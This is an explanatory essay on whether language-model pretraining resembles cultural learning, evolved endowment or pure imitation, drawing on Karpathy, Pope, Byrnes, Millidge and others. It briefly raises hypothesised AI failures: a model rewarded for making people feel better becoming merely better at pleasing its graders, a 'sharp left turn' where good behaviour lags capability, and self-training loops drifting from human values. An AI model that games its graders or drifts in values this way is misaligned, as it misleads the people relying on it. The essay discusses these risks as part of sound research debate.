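# Pretraining on human text: cultural learning, evolved endowment, or neither

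## How language models are trained and how people come by their values

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of human writing. In post-training, developers adjust the model with worked examples and rewards. A developer might, for example, use post-training to reward a model for making people feel better. Is that like praising a child who already has a culture, or like raising a newborn, with pretraining in the role of evolution? Or is it like neither, because pretraining copies human behaviour in a way that no child does?

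Some researchers compare pretraining on human text to cultural learning, some to evolved endowment, and some to neither. The disagreement matters in practice because people use the comparison to guess how a reward in later training would change a model, such as whether it would make the model kinder or only better at pleasing whoever grades it.

### Pretraining and the base model

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the unfinished sentence "The boy was crying, so the nurse took his", a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It might give 60 per cent to "hand", 15 per cent to "temperature" and almost nothing to "bicycle" (the numbers are invented). If the original text continued with "hand", the training algorithm computes an error, or loss, equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave "hand". The loss is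 about 0.51 at 60 per cent and would have been about 1.90 at 15 per cent. The algorithm then shifts the model's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, in the direction that reduces the loss, and moves on to the next token.

Nobody tells the model what a nurse is, or why a crying child might want a hand to hold, but training favours picking up such regularities because they improve the model's predictions. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that pretraining stores knowledge and, separately, sets up general machinery for recognising and continuing patterns.

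Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many different characters, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Their employer, Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes AI assistants as "grown" rather than programmed like ordinary software, and says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default result.

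### Post-training and reinforcement learning

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the whole sequence because *Olmo 3* (2025) documents every stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the training data sizes for the seven-billion-parameter version. The base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion from a second mix of text. The variant that reasons at length before it answers was then post-trained on about 2.3 million worked examples, 200,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

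The worked examples come first, each pairing a prompt with a good response. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the model trains on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, so the learning rule stays the same when post-training begins and only the text changes. In this case, two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the examples.

The model learns preferences from the paired responses. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and the model then learns to produce responses that this network scores highly. Olmo 3 skips the second network and trains the model directly on the pairs.

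In reinforcement learning proper, unlike in prediction, no text supplies the right answer. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A fixed rule can score answers to a maths problem by checking the final number. No such rule can score whether an answer makes people feel better, so a developer who wanted to reward that would need people's ratings or another model's predictions of them. Developers also choose the sequence of stages. The Olmo 3 family includes models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no worked examples or preference pairs in between.

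### Learning inside a conversation

A model can also adapt without changing its weights. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a base model will probably continue with "pain", because the two examples indicate that the task is translation into French. Researchers call this in-context learning. Karpathy described it to Patel as pattern completion within the text currently in front of the model. He compared that text to working memory, and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

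Patel gave rough numbers for the contrast. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of its training text, whereas each token in its current context takes up 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times as much. How in-context learning works internally is less clear. Karpathy thinks the network may run something like a small training loop internally, and he mentioned experiments on simple line-fitting problems that suggest this, but he did not claim to know.

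### What people inherit and what they learn

Human values come partly from genes, partly from a person's own experience and partly from other people.

Genes supply a body, a brain that can learn, and some behaviour that needs no learning. Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. Human newborns can do far less, though Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, cites evidence in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) that the human brainstem steers attention towards faces and speech. As Patel pointed out to Karpathy, DNA holds far too little information to list the strength of every connection in a brain. Much of that information must therefore be instructions for growing a brain and for learning.

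Experience fills in a great deal after that. A child learns that stoves burn and that a certain aunt gives sweets. Other people supply the language, the manners and most of the ideas about which acts deserve admiration. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), treats culture as a separate channel, because what an animal has learned is lost when it dies unless another animal has already picked it up. In Pope's deliberately crude estimate, a brain that updates itself twice a second goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection takes one step. Even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The inputs are guesses, but even if the result were 100 times too high, culture would still advance about 1,000 times as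 fast.

Inheritance and culture also affect each other. A child born with the capacity for shame still has to learn what counts as shameful in their family and at their school.

### A brain in two parts

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes, a former physicist at the Astera Institute, proposes dividing the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. In his account, the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume and consists mainly of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. At first its outputs help the animal no more often than chance would, but they become useful as the animal learns. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and works from birth using circuits that the genes lay down.

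When Byrnes calls the learning part of the brain nearly blank at birth, he means only its content. He allows for innate learning rules, a wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. He also allows that some learning may happen in the womb.

The steering part can act alone. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to another that makes them run. The steering part also trains the learning part, mainly through reward, and Byrnes uses this to explain how broadly similar cortices do such different things in different species. Roughly speaking, a human brainstem produces reward for social standing, and a squirrel's produces it for burying nuts.

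In Byrnes's terms, reward is a signal inside the brain, so cheese is not a reward, though eating it causes reward in a hungry mouse. An innate drive is a circuit in the steering part of the brain that issues reward or punishment. A desire is a learned idea that has come to seem good because reward followed it. For example, wanting to get out of debt is a desire that grows out of innate drives, even though no gene encodes the idea of debt.

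Byrnes presents all of this as a hypothesis and says he isn't sure how mainstream it is. Some of the support comes from infants. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, head or limb movements at birth and takes over slowly through the first year and beyond. But infant behaviour is hard to interpret, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out their tongue.

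In the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone explains Byrnes's theory and cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues. The study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if those regions held a lot of specialised innate circuitry. The finding is weaker evidence that the cortex starts out empty, and Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details.

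### How shame attaches to a famous scientist

If the steering part holds only innate circuits, it cannot represent most of what people care about. Marblestone gives Patel an example in the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He imagines that he has described a theory badly on the podcast and that Yann LeCun, a famous AI scientist associated with the theory, is listening and is annoyed. The thought triggers shame and a wish to hide. Shame is innate, but Marblestone had to learn about LeCun, podcasts and scientists, and natural selection could not have built circuits for any of them. How, then, does a thought about learned things trigger an innate response?

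Byrnes's answer is a set of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explains them with a simpler case. Something small and dark skitters towards a person. The brainstem detects it with its own crude visual system, and the person flinches, which brings a punishment signal. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives input from across the learned model of the world and learns to predict whether a flinch is about to happen. Inputs that improve the prediction keep their connections, including the neurons that represent "spider", and the rest fade. From then on, the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger the predictor, and through it the innate reaction.

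The thought of LeCun's annoyance would come to trigger shame by the same steps. The steering part has some innate cues for friendliness and social standing, and innate responses to them. A predictor learns which ideas tend to come just before those responses. In someone who has spent a career among scientists, those ideas will include an eminent colleague's annoyance. The genes need to specify the response and a predictor that can learn to anticipate it, but not the idea.

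In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that this arrangement lets people receive reward or punishment merely by thinking, unlike most reinforcement learning in AI research. If the brain punished only the sight of a spider, a person could feel better by shutting their eyes, and would soon learn to treat unseen spiders as harmless. Because the predictor responds to the belief that a spider is near, the punishment continues even when their eyes are shut.

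Marblestone told Patel that the proposal is very speculative and that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be. Byrnes's own 2026 preprint on the subject, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, is subtitled "a sketch".

### Sympathy reward and approval reward

Byrnes traces much of human social feeling to one hypothesised circuit, centred on a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Social drives 1* he divides the circuit's output into four signals, according to whether the brain treats another person as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. Two of the signals concern enemies. A developer might try to imitate the other two, which concern friends and people you look up to.

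Sympathy reward is an innate signal that makes a person feel good when someone else feels good and bad when someone else feels bad. Belief alone can trigger it. For example, when a woman hears over the phone that a friend in another city is in pain, her own mood sinks even though she hasn't seen the friend suffer.

Approval reward is an innate signal that makes a person feel good when others, present or imagined, feel good about them, and bad when others feel bad about them. In Byrnes's example, someone important makes a confusing remark, and an hour later the listener realises it was a compliment. The listener feels pleasure at that moment, although nothing outside their head has changed.

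Sympathy reward and approval reward can both occur in one episode. Byrnes attributes the relief people feel after helping a friend out of trouble to sympathy reward. Helpers often end up feeling better than they did before the trouble began, and he attributes this additional good feeling to approval reward. The two can also conflict. Sympathy reward makes suffering unpleasant to notice, so people can feel better by looking away as well as by helping. Byrnes suggests that people keep looking partly because they enjoy picturing how compassionate they appear to others.

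Language models have no hypothalamus, but they behave to some extent as if they had approval reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes attributes this to their imitation of people who do have it. When a developer adds a reward for making people feel better, the model can already write like a considerate person.

### The three readings side by side

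Pope, Karpathy and Byrnes disagree about what that system corresponds to in a human life. Pope compares AI training to learning within a lifetime, which fits the cultural reading. Karpathy has called pretraining "crappy evolution", which is the evolutionary reading. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* for the imitation reading, in which pretraining turns observed text directly into behaviour, a process with no counterpart in the human brain.

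| Reading | Text in pretraining | Reward in post-training | Built-in structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural | What a child absorbs from the people around it | Praise and blame for a child who already has a culture | The network's design and learning rule, in the place of genes |
| Evolutionary | A substitute for the ancestral past that shaped the species | What a newborn meets with after birth | The pretrained weights, in the place of what a newborn inherits |
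| Imitation | Human behaviour that the model copies directly | A selection among behaviours that the model has already copied | The network's design and learning rule, with no innate drives behind the copying |

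## The case that pretraining is like learning a culture

The cultural reading starts from a parallel between people and language models. People learn about promises, alibis, thank-you letters and the presumption of innocence from other people, not from their genes, and a language model can learn about them from what people have written.

Suppose a man in a novel promises his dying brother that he will keep the family farm, then sells it a year later. To predict the next few pages, a model has to give a high probability to his sister's anger and his excuses, and a low probability to nobody caring. Its training text contains a vast number of similar cases in stories, court judgments, advice columns and forum arguments. A model that predicts them well has learned a great deal about promises and what people think of those who break them, and it has learned this within one training run, as a person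 does within one life.

People depend heavily on this kind of learning. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that humans now learn many survival skills from their culture that were once instinctive. When a European expedition in Australia lost its camels, the animals survived and left large feral herds, because camels can smell water a mile away and digest foods that would poison a person. People are worse than chimpanzees at detoxifying food, since cultural practices now detoxify it for them.

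Henrich also explained when it helps to learn from others. If the world changes slowly, natural selection can build the right response into the genes. If it changes very fast, the previous generation's knowledge is out of date, and individuals do better to learn on their own. Cultural learning works best at rates of change between these two. Norms about property or marriage mostly change over generations, which would put them in that middle range.

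Upbringing affects what people pursue as well as what they know how to do. In patent records, Henrich said, people whose parent of the same sex held patents in a narrow field were nine times more likely to patent in that field themselves. The fields are as fine as natural versus synthetic adhesives, and it is hard to imagine genes for that. (Parents may also pass on contacts and money, of course.)

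People copy much of their culture without understanding the reasons for it, so a model that only copies patterns could still be learning in a similar way. Three anthropologists asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania how their bows worked. The hunters knew some of the mechanics but could not explain the role of compression in the wood or say what would happen with a different wood. When researchers ask people why they keep a food taboo that protects them from marine toxins, a typical answer is that it is their custom.

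### Pope's argument from learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope reached his view by arguing against the comparison between AI training and human evolution. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up, and they cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope's essay on the speed of culture, first posted as *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that AI training lacks the structure that produced the leap in human abilities.

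The argument builds on Pope's point that most animals' learning dies with them, whereas humans pass some of theirs on. Pope likens this to knowledge distillation, a technique in which a trained network supplies training data for a new one. On this account, the human leap came when people began passing on some of what they learned, while individual brains had been improving smoothly all along.

AI developers don't face a comparable loss. To imitate evolution, they would have to train millions of small networks from random weights, delete them all, adjust the design slightly and start again, which would waste nearly all the computation. Instead they put most of their computation into one large run and keep the resulting weights. Searching for good settings takes comparatively little. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some aspects of the final model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to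 10,000 times less computation. Each new large model usually starts from scratch, as each child does, but both can learn from the knowledge of earlier generations.

Pope uses this to address a common warning about values, that evolution "trained" humans to have descendants, but they used contraception and pursued other things once their circumstances changed. Pope replies that no human brain ever received a training signal for its number of descendants. A brain learns during its own life, from rewards and from errors in its predictions. An ancient forager and a modern office worker are therefore two separate training runs on different data, rather than finished systems moved to a new setting.

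If so, we should look for the origin of a person's values in their experience, and of a model's values in its data. Pope expects that replacing Adam, a standard training algorithm, with a newer one called LION would hardly change how nice a language model is, but that changing the data could. Experiments can test this expectation.

Shard theory, a view of values that Pope helped develop, rests on the same comparison. Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Pope, describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. On this view, an agent's values are a collection of desires that different situations activate, with no single goal behind them all.

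One objection to Pope's history is that many animals pass on some learning without genes: the young imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. If animals could already do this, the human take-off may have depended more on a particular invention, such as language, than on an end to the general loss of what each generation learned. Pope's defenders can answer that animals pass on little general knowledge without language. The dispute matters a good deal for forecasts of sudden AI progress but less for the origin of values, because on either account modern people learn from knowledge that has built up outside the genome.

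A bigger problem for the cultural reading is that Pope argues mainly against the comparison with evolution. He says in a footnote that he finds human lifetime learning more informative about AI than evolution, which he considers a very low bar, but not especially informative. A human life also includes hunger, touch and injury as well as language, so even if pretraining resembles learning within a lifetime, it resembles learning a culture only if people get their values mostly from what others say and write.

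### Millidge's argument that values are mostly linguistic

Beren Millidge, a neuroscience and machine learning researcher, argues that the human cortex learns to predict what the senses will deliver next, including speech, largely without reward. In his account, concepts such as "fair" and "selfish" help it to predict because people constantly use them to judge one another and to instruct children. A child who can predict that other people will call it selfish to take the last biscuit has the concept of selfishness, even if the child doesn't mind being selfish.

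Reward becomes attached to the concept later, when adults praise the child for sharing and scold them for grabbing. Part of the brain learns to predict reward from the concepts that are active at the time. This resembles Byrnes's account of how shame attaches to a famous scientist, but Millidge puts more weight on how the brain arranges its concepts before reward arrives.

He thinks of each concept as a point in a space, as in a language model, where a concept corresponds to a list of numbers and related concepts have similar lists. Real lists are far longer, but suppose that "sharing" is at (0.9, 0.2), "lending" at (0.8, 0.3) and "tidiness" at (0.1, 0.9), all invented numbers, and that experience teaches the child's brain to predict reward from the first number alone. It then predicts a reward of 0.9 for sharing, 0.1 for tidiness and 0.8 for lending, even though nobody has ever praised the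 child for lending. Prediction has determined which concepts lie close together, and therefore how far the effect of praise extends to related concepts.

Millidge uses the same mechanism to explain why political opinions cluster. If someone approves of one policy and constantly hears people mention a second policy alongside it, the two concepts move closer and some of the approval spreads to the second, even if the policies have no logical connection. He thinks most propaganda works this way.

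Millidge says innate rewards are strong and frequent for food, water and shelter but give little guidance once those needs are met, so they don't determine most values directly. Hunger does not help a well-fed person decide whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. The answer that comes to mind depends on what their culture has taught them to expect of someone in their position. Millidge accepts that people have an innate drive for status. But the conduct that earns status in a monastery would not earn it on a trading floor, so the drive alone does not determine how a person will behave.

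If Millidge is right, language is the main source of values for people as well as for models. Genes would supply some reasons to care, but people would learn most of what they care about from other people's words. For example, people give up money and sometimes their lives to oppose injustice, which no sense organ detects. They must first learn the concept, and they learn it largely from talk, stories and instruction, which a training corpus records in great quantity. On this view, pretraining would reproduce a large part of human moral development, and rewards in post-training would attach liking or aversion to concepts the model already has.

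The qualification "already has" matters because a historian of religion can predict what a strict Calvinist would say about gambling without becoming a Calvinist. Millidge's account likewise implies that prediction alone gives a learner the concept of a value, with no pull towards it beyond its associations with other concepts. Whether reward could supply that pull in a learner without innate drives is a further question. Millidge thinks innate circuits matter much less than Byrnes does for the values that people would want an AI to have.

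Millidge also claims more than he needs to when he uses the word "linguistic". In reply to an objection, he explained that he meant abstract concepts in general, which he thinks mostly correspond to words. But a toddler may form some idea of fairness by watching an adult divide a cake. If much moral learning happens this way, values could still be learned concepts, as he says, without coming mainly from text.

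Millidge's evidence from language models is thin. He reports that ChatGPT would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump, refused to name Jews involved in the Atlantic slave trade, and denied that the English or French are indigenous peoples of Europe. He doubts that OpenAI's raters had scored such specific cases, and infers that the model applied more general lessons from their ratings to these cases, using associations it had learned from text. His inference is plausible, but it rests on a few anecdotes about one chatbot, and he had no access to OpenAI's rating data. He describes his account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects, though he believes the central point.

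### Learner or medium

Pope and Millidge both treat the model as the learner. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, also call models cultural, but they don't see the model as a learner. They argue that people learn culture from other people, and that a large model is a new medium for doing so, like print or internet search. On this view, a model can give people access to culture without having learned it, as a library catalogue does.

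They also compare models to markets. A price compresses many facts about mines, ships and factories into one number, and a buyer can act on it without knowing those facts. A model compresses a huge body of writing into an incomplete but usable form, and lets people rework it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. They think people see a chatbot as an agent because stories have always passed on information through invented characters, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

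Cosma Shalizi (2025), a statistician and one of the four, gives a stricter definition. Culture always passes between minds in some outward form, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration, and a cultural technology is any technology that changes how this happens. Language models fit that definition, as do writing and sound recording. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi add that someone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to individual sources and their authors, and that the user has a real relation to those authors, though the machine hides it.

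What a later reward would mean depends on whether the model is a learner or a medium. Rewarding a learner for making people feel better is something like praising a child. Rewarding a medium for this is more like a librarian moving the comforting books to the front table, which would cheer visitors up without making the library any kinder.

Farrell and colleagues base their view on the claim that people, unlike large models, can perceive a changing world and act on it, revise beliefs as evidence comes in, and form new goals and values. They also say that more data and computing power will not turn such models into agents, and *AI as Social Technology* still calls it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This is the weakest part of the case. Developers now use rewards to train models for long tasks in which the model, unlike a catalogue, acts, checks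 the result and changes its approach.

The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because a person can be both a product of a culture and a means of passing it on, as a schoolteacher is. The medium version fits a base model, which will continue a fraudster's email as readily as a sermon. A model is harder to describe as only a channel between people once post-training has given it one fairly stable way of behaving.

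### How a corpus differs from an upbringing

If the model is a learner, its education is unusual. A child grows up in one culture, or perhaps two or three, while a model trains on the writing of a great many. Its training text includes prayers and attacks on prayer, and accounts of the same war from both sides. Millidge notes that people also filter what they take in, ignoring some sources as hostile and giving extra weight to people they feel close to. A model in pretraining doesn't filter text this way, and learns from whatever the developers have left in.

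Defenders of the cultural view can reply that training on many kinds of text does not force a model to blend them. To predict both a sermon and a satire of it, a model has to use the context to tell them apart. Bilingual children do something similar when they speak a different language to each grandmother. Post-training can then favour one set of manners and principles over the rest.

That answers the worry about confusion better than the worry about balance. Farrell and colleagues point out that models reproduce their training text most accurately in common situations and least accurately in rare ones. Models may therefore represent cultures that have produced little text poorly, and widespread use of such models could make culture more uniform. Farrell and colleagues also see variety as an opportunity, and suggest that models with different perspectives could debate one another. But even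 after pretraining on a perfectly balanced corpus, a model would know about many cultures without having one of its own in the way a child does.

A child also has teachers and friends who respond to what that particular child does. Nobody who wrote the training text was addressing the model, but the text contains a lot of teaching, such as textbooks, letters from parents, and forum threads where strangers correct each other's manners. A model can learn from lessons meant for others, as younger children learn from hearing an older sibling told off.

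Pretraining corrects the model's mistakes at every token, using what the writer wrote as the right answer. If a character in a story hits a dog, the loss is lower when the model predicts the blow than when it predicts that the character will decide against it. A parent who taught like this would train a child to describe people accurately, with no preference for how the child should behave.

Teaching in the ordinary sense comes with post-training. Farrell and colleagues mention tens of thousands of human workers who rate models' outputs, which means the feedback depends on what the model itself has produced. These raters are teachers of a kind, but they arrive after the model has taken in the culture, whereas a child learns what people do and what they approve of at the same time. Peers are harder to find, because raters judge a model's answers but do not grow up alongside it, compete with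 it or make up with it after a quarrel.

The hardest difference to answer is that a model in pretraining takes no part in what it reads about, since its predictions never change the text. Children take part in the life around them, and some skills seem to require this. According to Henrich, hunters in foraging societies are fastest in their early twenties, but the best hunters are between 36 and 40 because learning the tracks and habits of the animals takes that long.

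One reply is that people also learn about places and events they had no part in. A schoolchild can come to detest slavery through books alone. Another reply is that models have begun to add to the culture, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. In Constitutional AI, for instance, a model rewrites its own answers and then trains on the results. Pope thinks this kind of loop resembles human cultural development more than other routes to rapid AI progress do. He also thinks it is riskier, because repeated rounds could lead a model away from human values, though he expects people can manage the risk.

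Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested how closely text passed between models behaves like language passed between people. They used two models with about seven billion parameters each. For ten generations, a model generated 50,000 passages, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on them and generated the next 50,000. Each generation started from the same weights, much as each new human learner starts with the same inborn biases.

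The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. For example, "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event with the same construction. The score, a rank correlation between differences in meaning and differences in form, rose to a peak of 0.47 within the first three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Theories of cultural transmission predict this rise and fall, whereas simple degradation would produce only a fall.

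The structure lasted only when the researchers kept the 70 per cent of passages that another model scored highest for how well they communicated, for instance by whether a reader could recover facts from them. It did not last when they kept a random 70 per cent. Experiments with people have found something similar. A language passed down a chain of learners degenerates unless the learners have to use it to communicate. So models can act as links in a chain of cultural transmission, but only if the text has to communicate something to a reader. The experiment concerned grammar, and it does not show whether values would also last under the same filtering.

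Taking part in a culture also means having something to lose. A child who breaks a promise may lose a friend, but a model in pretraining isn't penalised for correctly predicting a broken promise. Rewards in post-training do give the model's behaviour consequences, though a lower score is very different from losing a friend. When Patel asked Henrich what AI might add to human innovation, Henrich said that people have the advantage of "having stuff they care about". Defenders of the cultural reading still have to explain how a learner could come to care about things through text, and whether it could do so without innate drives.

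## The case that pretraining stands in for evolution

On the evolutionary reading, a newborn corresponds to the base model, rather than to the untrained network as on the cultural reading. A brain at birth already has structure that natural selection built over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network before pretraining has only random weights. Something has to take the place of that inheritance before the network can learn much from experience and reward.

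### The cold start problem

Andrej Karpathy came to this view partly through a failed project at OpenAI, where he worked on agents that were supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. As he told Patel, an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. If a task takes 20 correct keystrokes in a row on a keyboard with 50 keys, random typing would succeed about once in 10³⁴ attempts. Developers now train agents to use computers by starting from a language model, which has already learned from text what a login button is for.

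Karpathy set out the argument in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), a response to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton would prefer a machine that learns from its own experience, without imitating human text at any stage. Karpathy doesn't accept the two usual examples offered as proof that this is possible, AlphaZero and animals. AlphaZero learned Go without seeing a human game, but Go is a small, closed world, and animals don't start from nothing. A zebra foal that began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does, would be unlikely to survive. Karpathy thinks much of what people call animal learning is really maturation, and that most of the rest adjusts something that already works.

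An artificial network with billions of weights also needs a good start. A single reward at the end of a long task carries very little information about any one weight, whereas text provides a correction at every token. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they have many internet documents, and training a network to predict them places what Karpathy calls "soft constraints" on its weights. His phrase "crappy evolution" refers to a practical substitute for evolution that brings a network to the point where it can learn from rewards.

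He calls language models ghosts rather than animals, describing them as imperfect replicas of the people whose documents they imitate. He suggests that they may be to animals what planes are to birds.

### Buckman's two phases

Jacob Buckman takes the comparison further in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He matches gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, with evolution, and he matches human learning with in-context learning. A model's life would then begin when a conversation starts and end when the conversation does.

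He argues that this removes several puzzles. Compared with human learning, gradient descent looks strange because the network needs far more examples, stops learning when training ends, and can suddenly lose one skill while acquiring another. It looks more ordinary compared with evolution, which is slow, needs an immense amount of experience, and also loses old abilities. One reader of the essay gave the example of our lineage losing the ability to breathe underwater. In-context learning, like human learning, is fast and needs only a few examples.

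Buckman also points to a mathematical connection. Under certain assumptions, natural selection follows the slope of fitness, as gradient descent follows the slope of the loss. Suppose equal numbers of birds have beaks 9, 10 and 11 millimetres long, leave 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 surviving offspring each, and pass on their beak length exactly. The average beak grows from 10 millimetres to about 10.07 in one generation. If the offspring numbers were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the slope would be twice as steep and the average would grow twice as much, to about 10.13. But selection follows the slope through births and deaths, while gradient descent calculates it for every weight at once.

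The second half of the analogy is weaker, because people keep what they learn for decades, whereas a model with fixed weights loses everything it learned in a conversation unless something saves the text. Buckman's version also differs from Karpathy's on post-training, which Buckman groups with pretraining because both use gradient descent. Rewarding a model for making people feel better would be more like breeding dogs for friendliness in Buckman's version, but part of a young animal's experience in Karpathy's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, places pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning within a lifetime.

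### Why models need trillions of tokens

A child becomes fluent after hearing tens of millions of words, while developers train a modern language model on tens of trillions of tokens. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) attribute this roughly millionfold gap to the child's inherited expectations about what a language can be, which a network has to extract from its training text. If so, those trillions of tokens should be compared with the experience of all the child's ancestors.

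Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, make the same argument from linguistics. In Dutch, "dat is" ("that is") can shrink to "das" in a main clause, but not in "ik weet wat dat is" ("I know what that is"). Children get this right without being taught it by their parents. Noam Chomsky proposes that in such cases children rely on a framework they are born with, which rules out most possible grammars before they hear a word. A network starts without this framework, so it needs enough text to rule those grammars out one by one. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro estimate that one person would need 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text. They got the figure from ChatGPT, but it is about right for 375 billion words read at 250 words a minute, day and night. At that pace, the 6 trillion tokens behind Olmo 3 would take about 34,000 years.

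The view that pretraining stands in for evolution makes a testable prediction. If training has given a model something like a child's inborn framework, the model should learn an unfamiliar human language from a small amount of text, but should struggle to learn an invented language that breaks the rules all human languages share.

Language models' lack of an evolved inheritance probably explains only part of why they need so much more language data than children. Much of the training text covers things that no child learns and no genome supplies, such as organic chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages at once. A learner can also get more out of the same text by rereading it. In the BabyLM challenge, where entrants train models on 10 or 100 million words, the winners go through that text hundreds of times.

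### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Patel's figure of three gigabytes uses a full byte for each base pair. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 2 terabytes, about 2,600 times as much as the genome.

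File size overstates how much information the weights store. But even if each weight held only two bits of usable information, the model would hold 250 gigabytes, more than 300 times as much as the genome. The genome also has to specify a liver and an immune system as well as a brain. Even if all of it went to specifying the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, there would be only one bit for every 16,000 synapses.

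Limited capacity is only part of the reason a genome cannot store a culture. The human genome's 775 megabytes could hold more than a thousand novels in plain text, but natural selection can add information only when the carriers of some mutation leave more descendants than their rivals, over many generations. Pretrained weights can store cultural knowledge that nobody has ever inherited genetically, such as the rules of cricket or the Dutch word for bread.

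Buckman concedes in a footnote that a model's parameters may hold more information than DNA does, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a baby. A reader replied that parameter counts are misleading because developers use densely connected layers for speed, and the part of the model that matters is probably much smaller.

A small genome can also specify a complex brain by encoding instructions for building it. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes an artificial version, in which one network acts as the genome and generates the weights of another. On two test tasks, the second network performed as well as one that learned its weights directly, and its weights were far more compressible. The bottleneck may even help by favouring general solutions over detailed ones.

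But instructions can compress only what has a pattern. A short rule can lay out millions of similar circuits in the visual cortex, but it can't generate the names of Henry VIII's wives. By this arithmetic, evolution could supply an excellent learner, but it could not supply anything like the contents of a base model.

### Byrnes's objection and the reply from function

Steven Byrnes objects to the analogy because he thinks evolution resembles a search over network architectures, learning settings and reward functions, while pretraining adjusts the weights within one architecture. For example, an engineer might replace a fully connected network with a convolutional one, which detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Trained on the same photographs, the new network will end up very different from the old one, even though it started with random weights and no pretraining.

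*“Learning from scratch” in the brain* illustrates the difference with an invented bird. Its brainstem can judge from birth whether a song is good but has no recipe for producing one, so the bird sings by trial and error until it produces a song that its brainstem judges good. Evolution has given the bird a way to judge songs and a way to practise, whereas pretraining would give it a huge collection of other birds' songs and no way to judge them. In Byrnes's mapping, the researchers who choose the architecture, the learning rule and the rewards stand in for evolution.

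Byrnes can accept the example of the zebra foal, because he attributes newborn behaviour to the brainstem and hypothalamus. His objection concerns the cortex and the rest of the Learning Subsystem, so it depends on his hypothesis that these regions start out without useful content. If the cortex turned out to contain much knowledge at birth, evolution would look more like pretraining than he allows.

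Karpathy's reply is that pretraining and evolution serve a similar function. Both provide a starting point from which further learning works, though they arrive at it differently. When Patel raised a similar objection, that evolution finds the algorithm for acquiring knowledge but does not supply the knowledge, Karpathy largely agreed. He said he was thinking as an engineer who wants something useful and can't run evolution.

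He also thinks pretraining gives models too much knowledge, which they rely on too heavily. When he wrote a small program for training chatbots, for example, coding models kept recommending the standard tool for coordinating eight processors, although he had deliberately written his own. Ideally, he says, developers would remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. Such a core would be closer to what a genome passes on than today's base models are.

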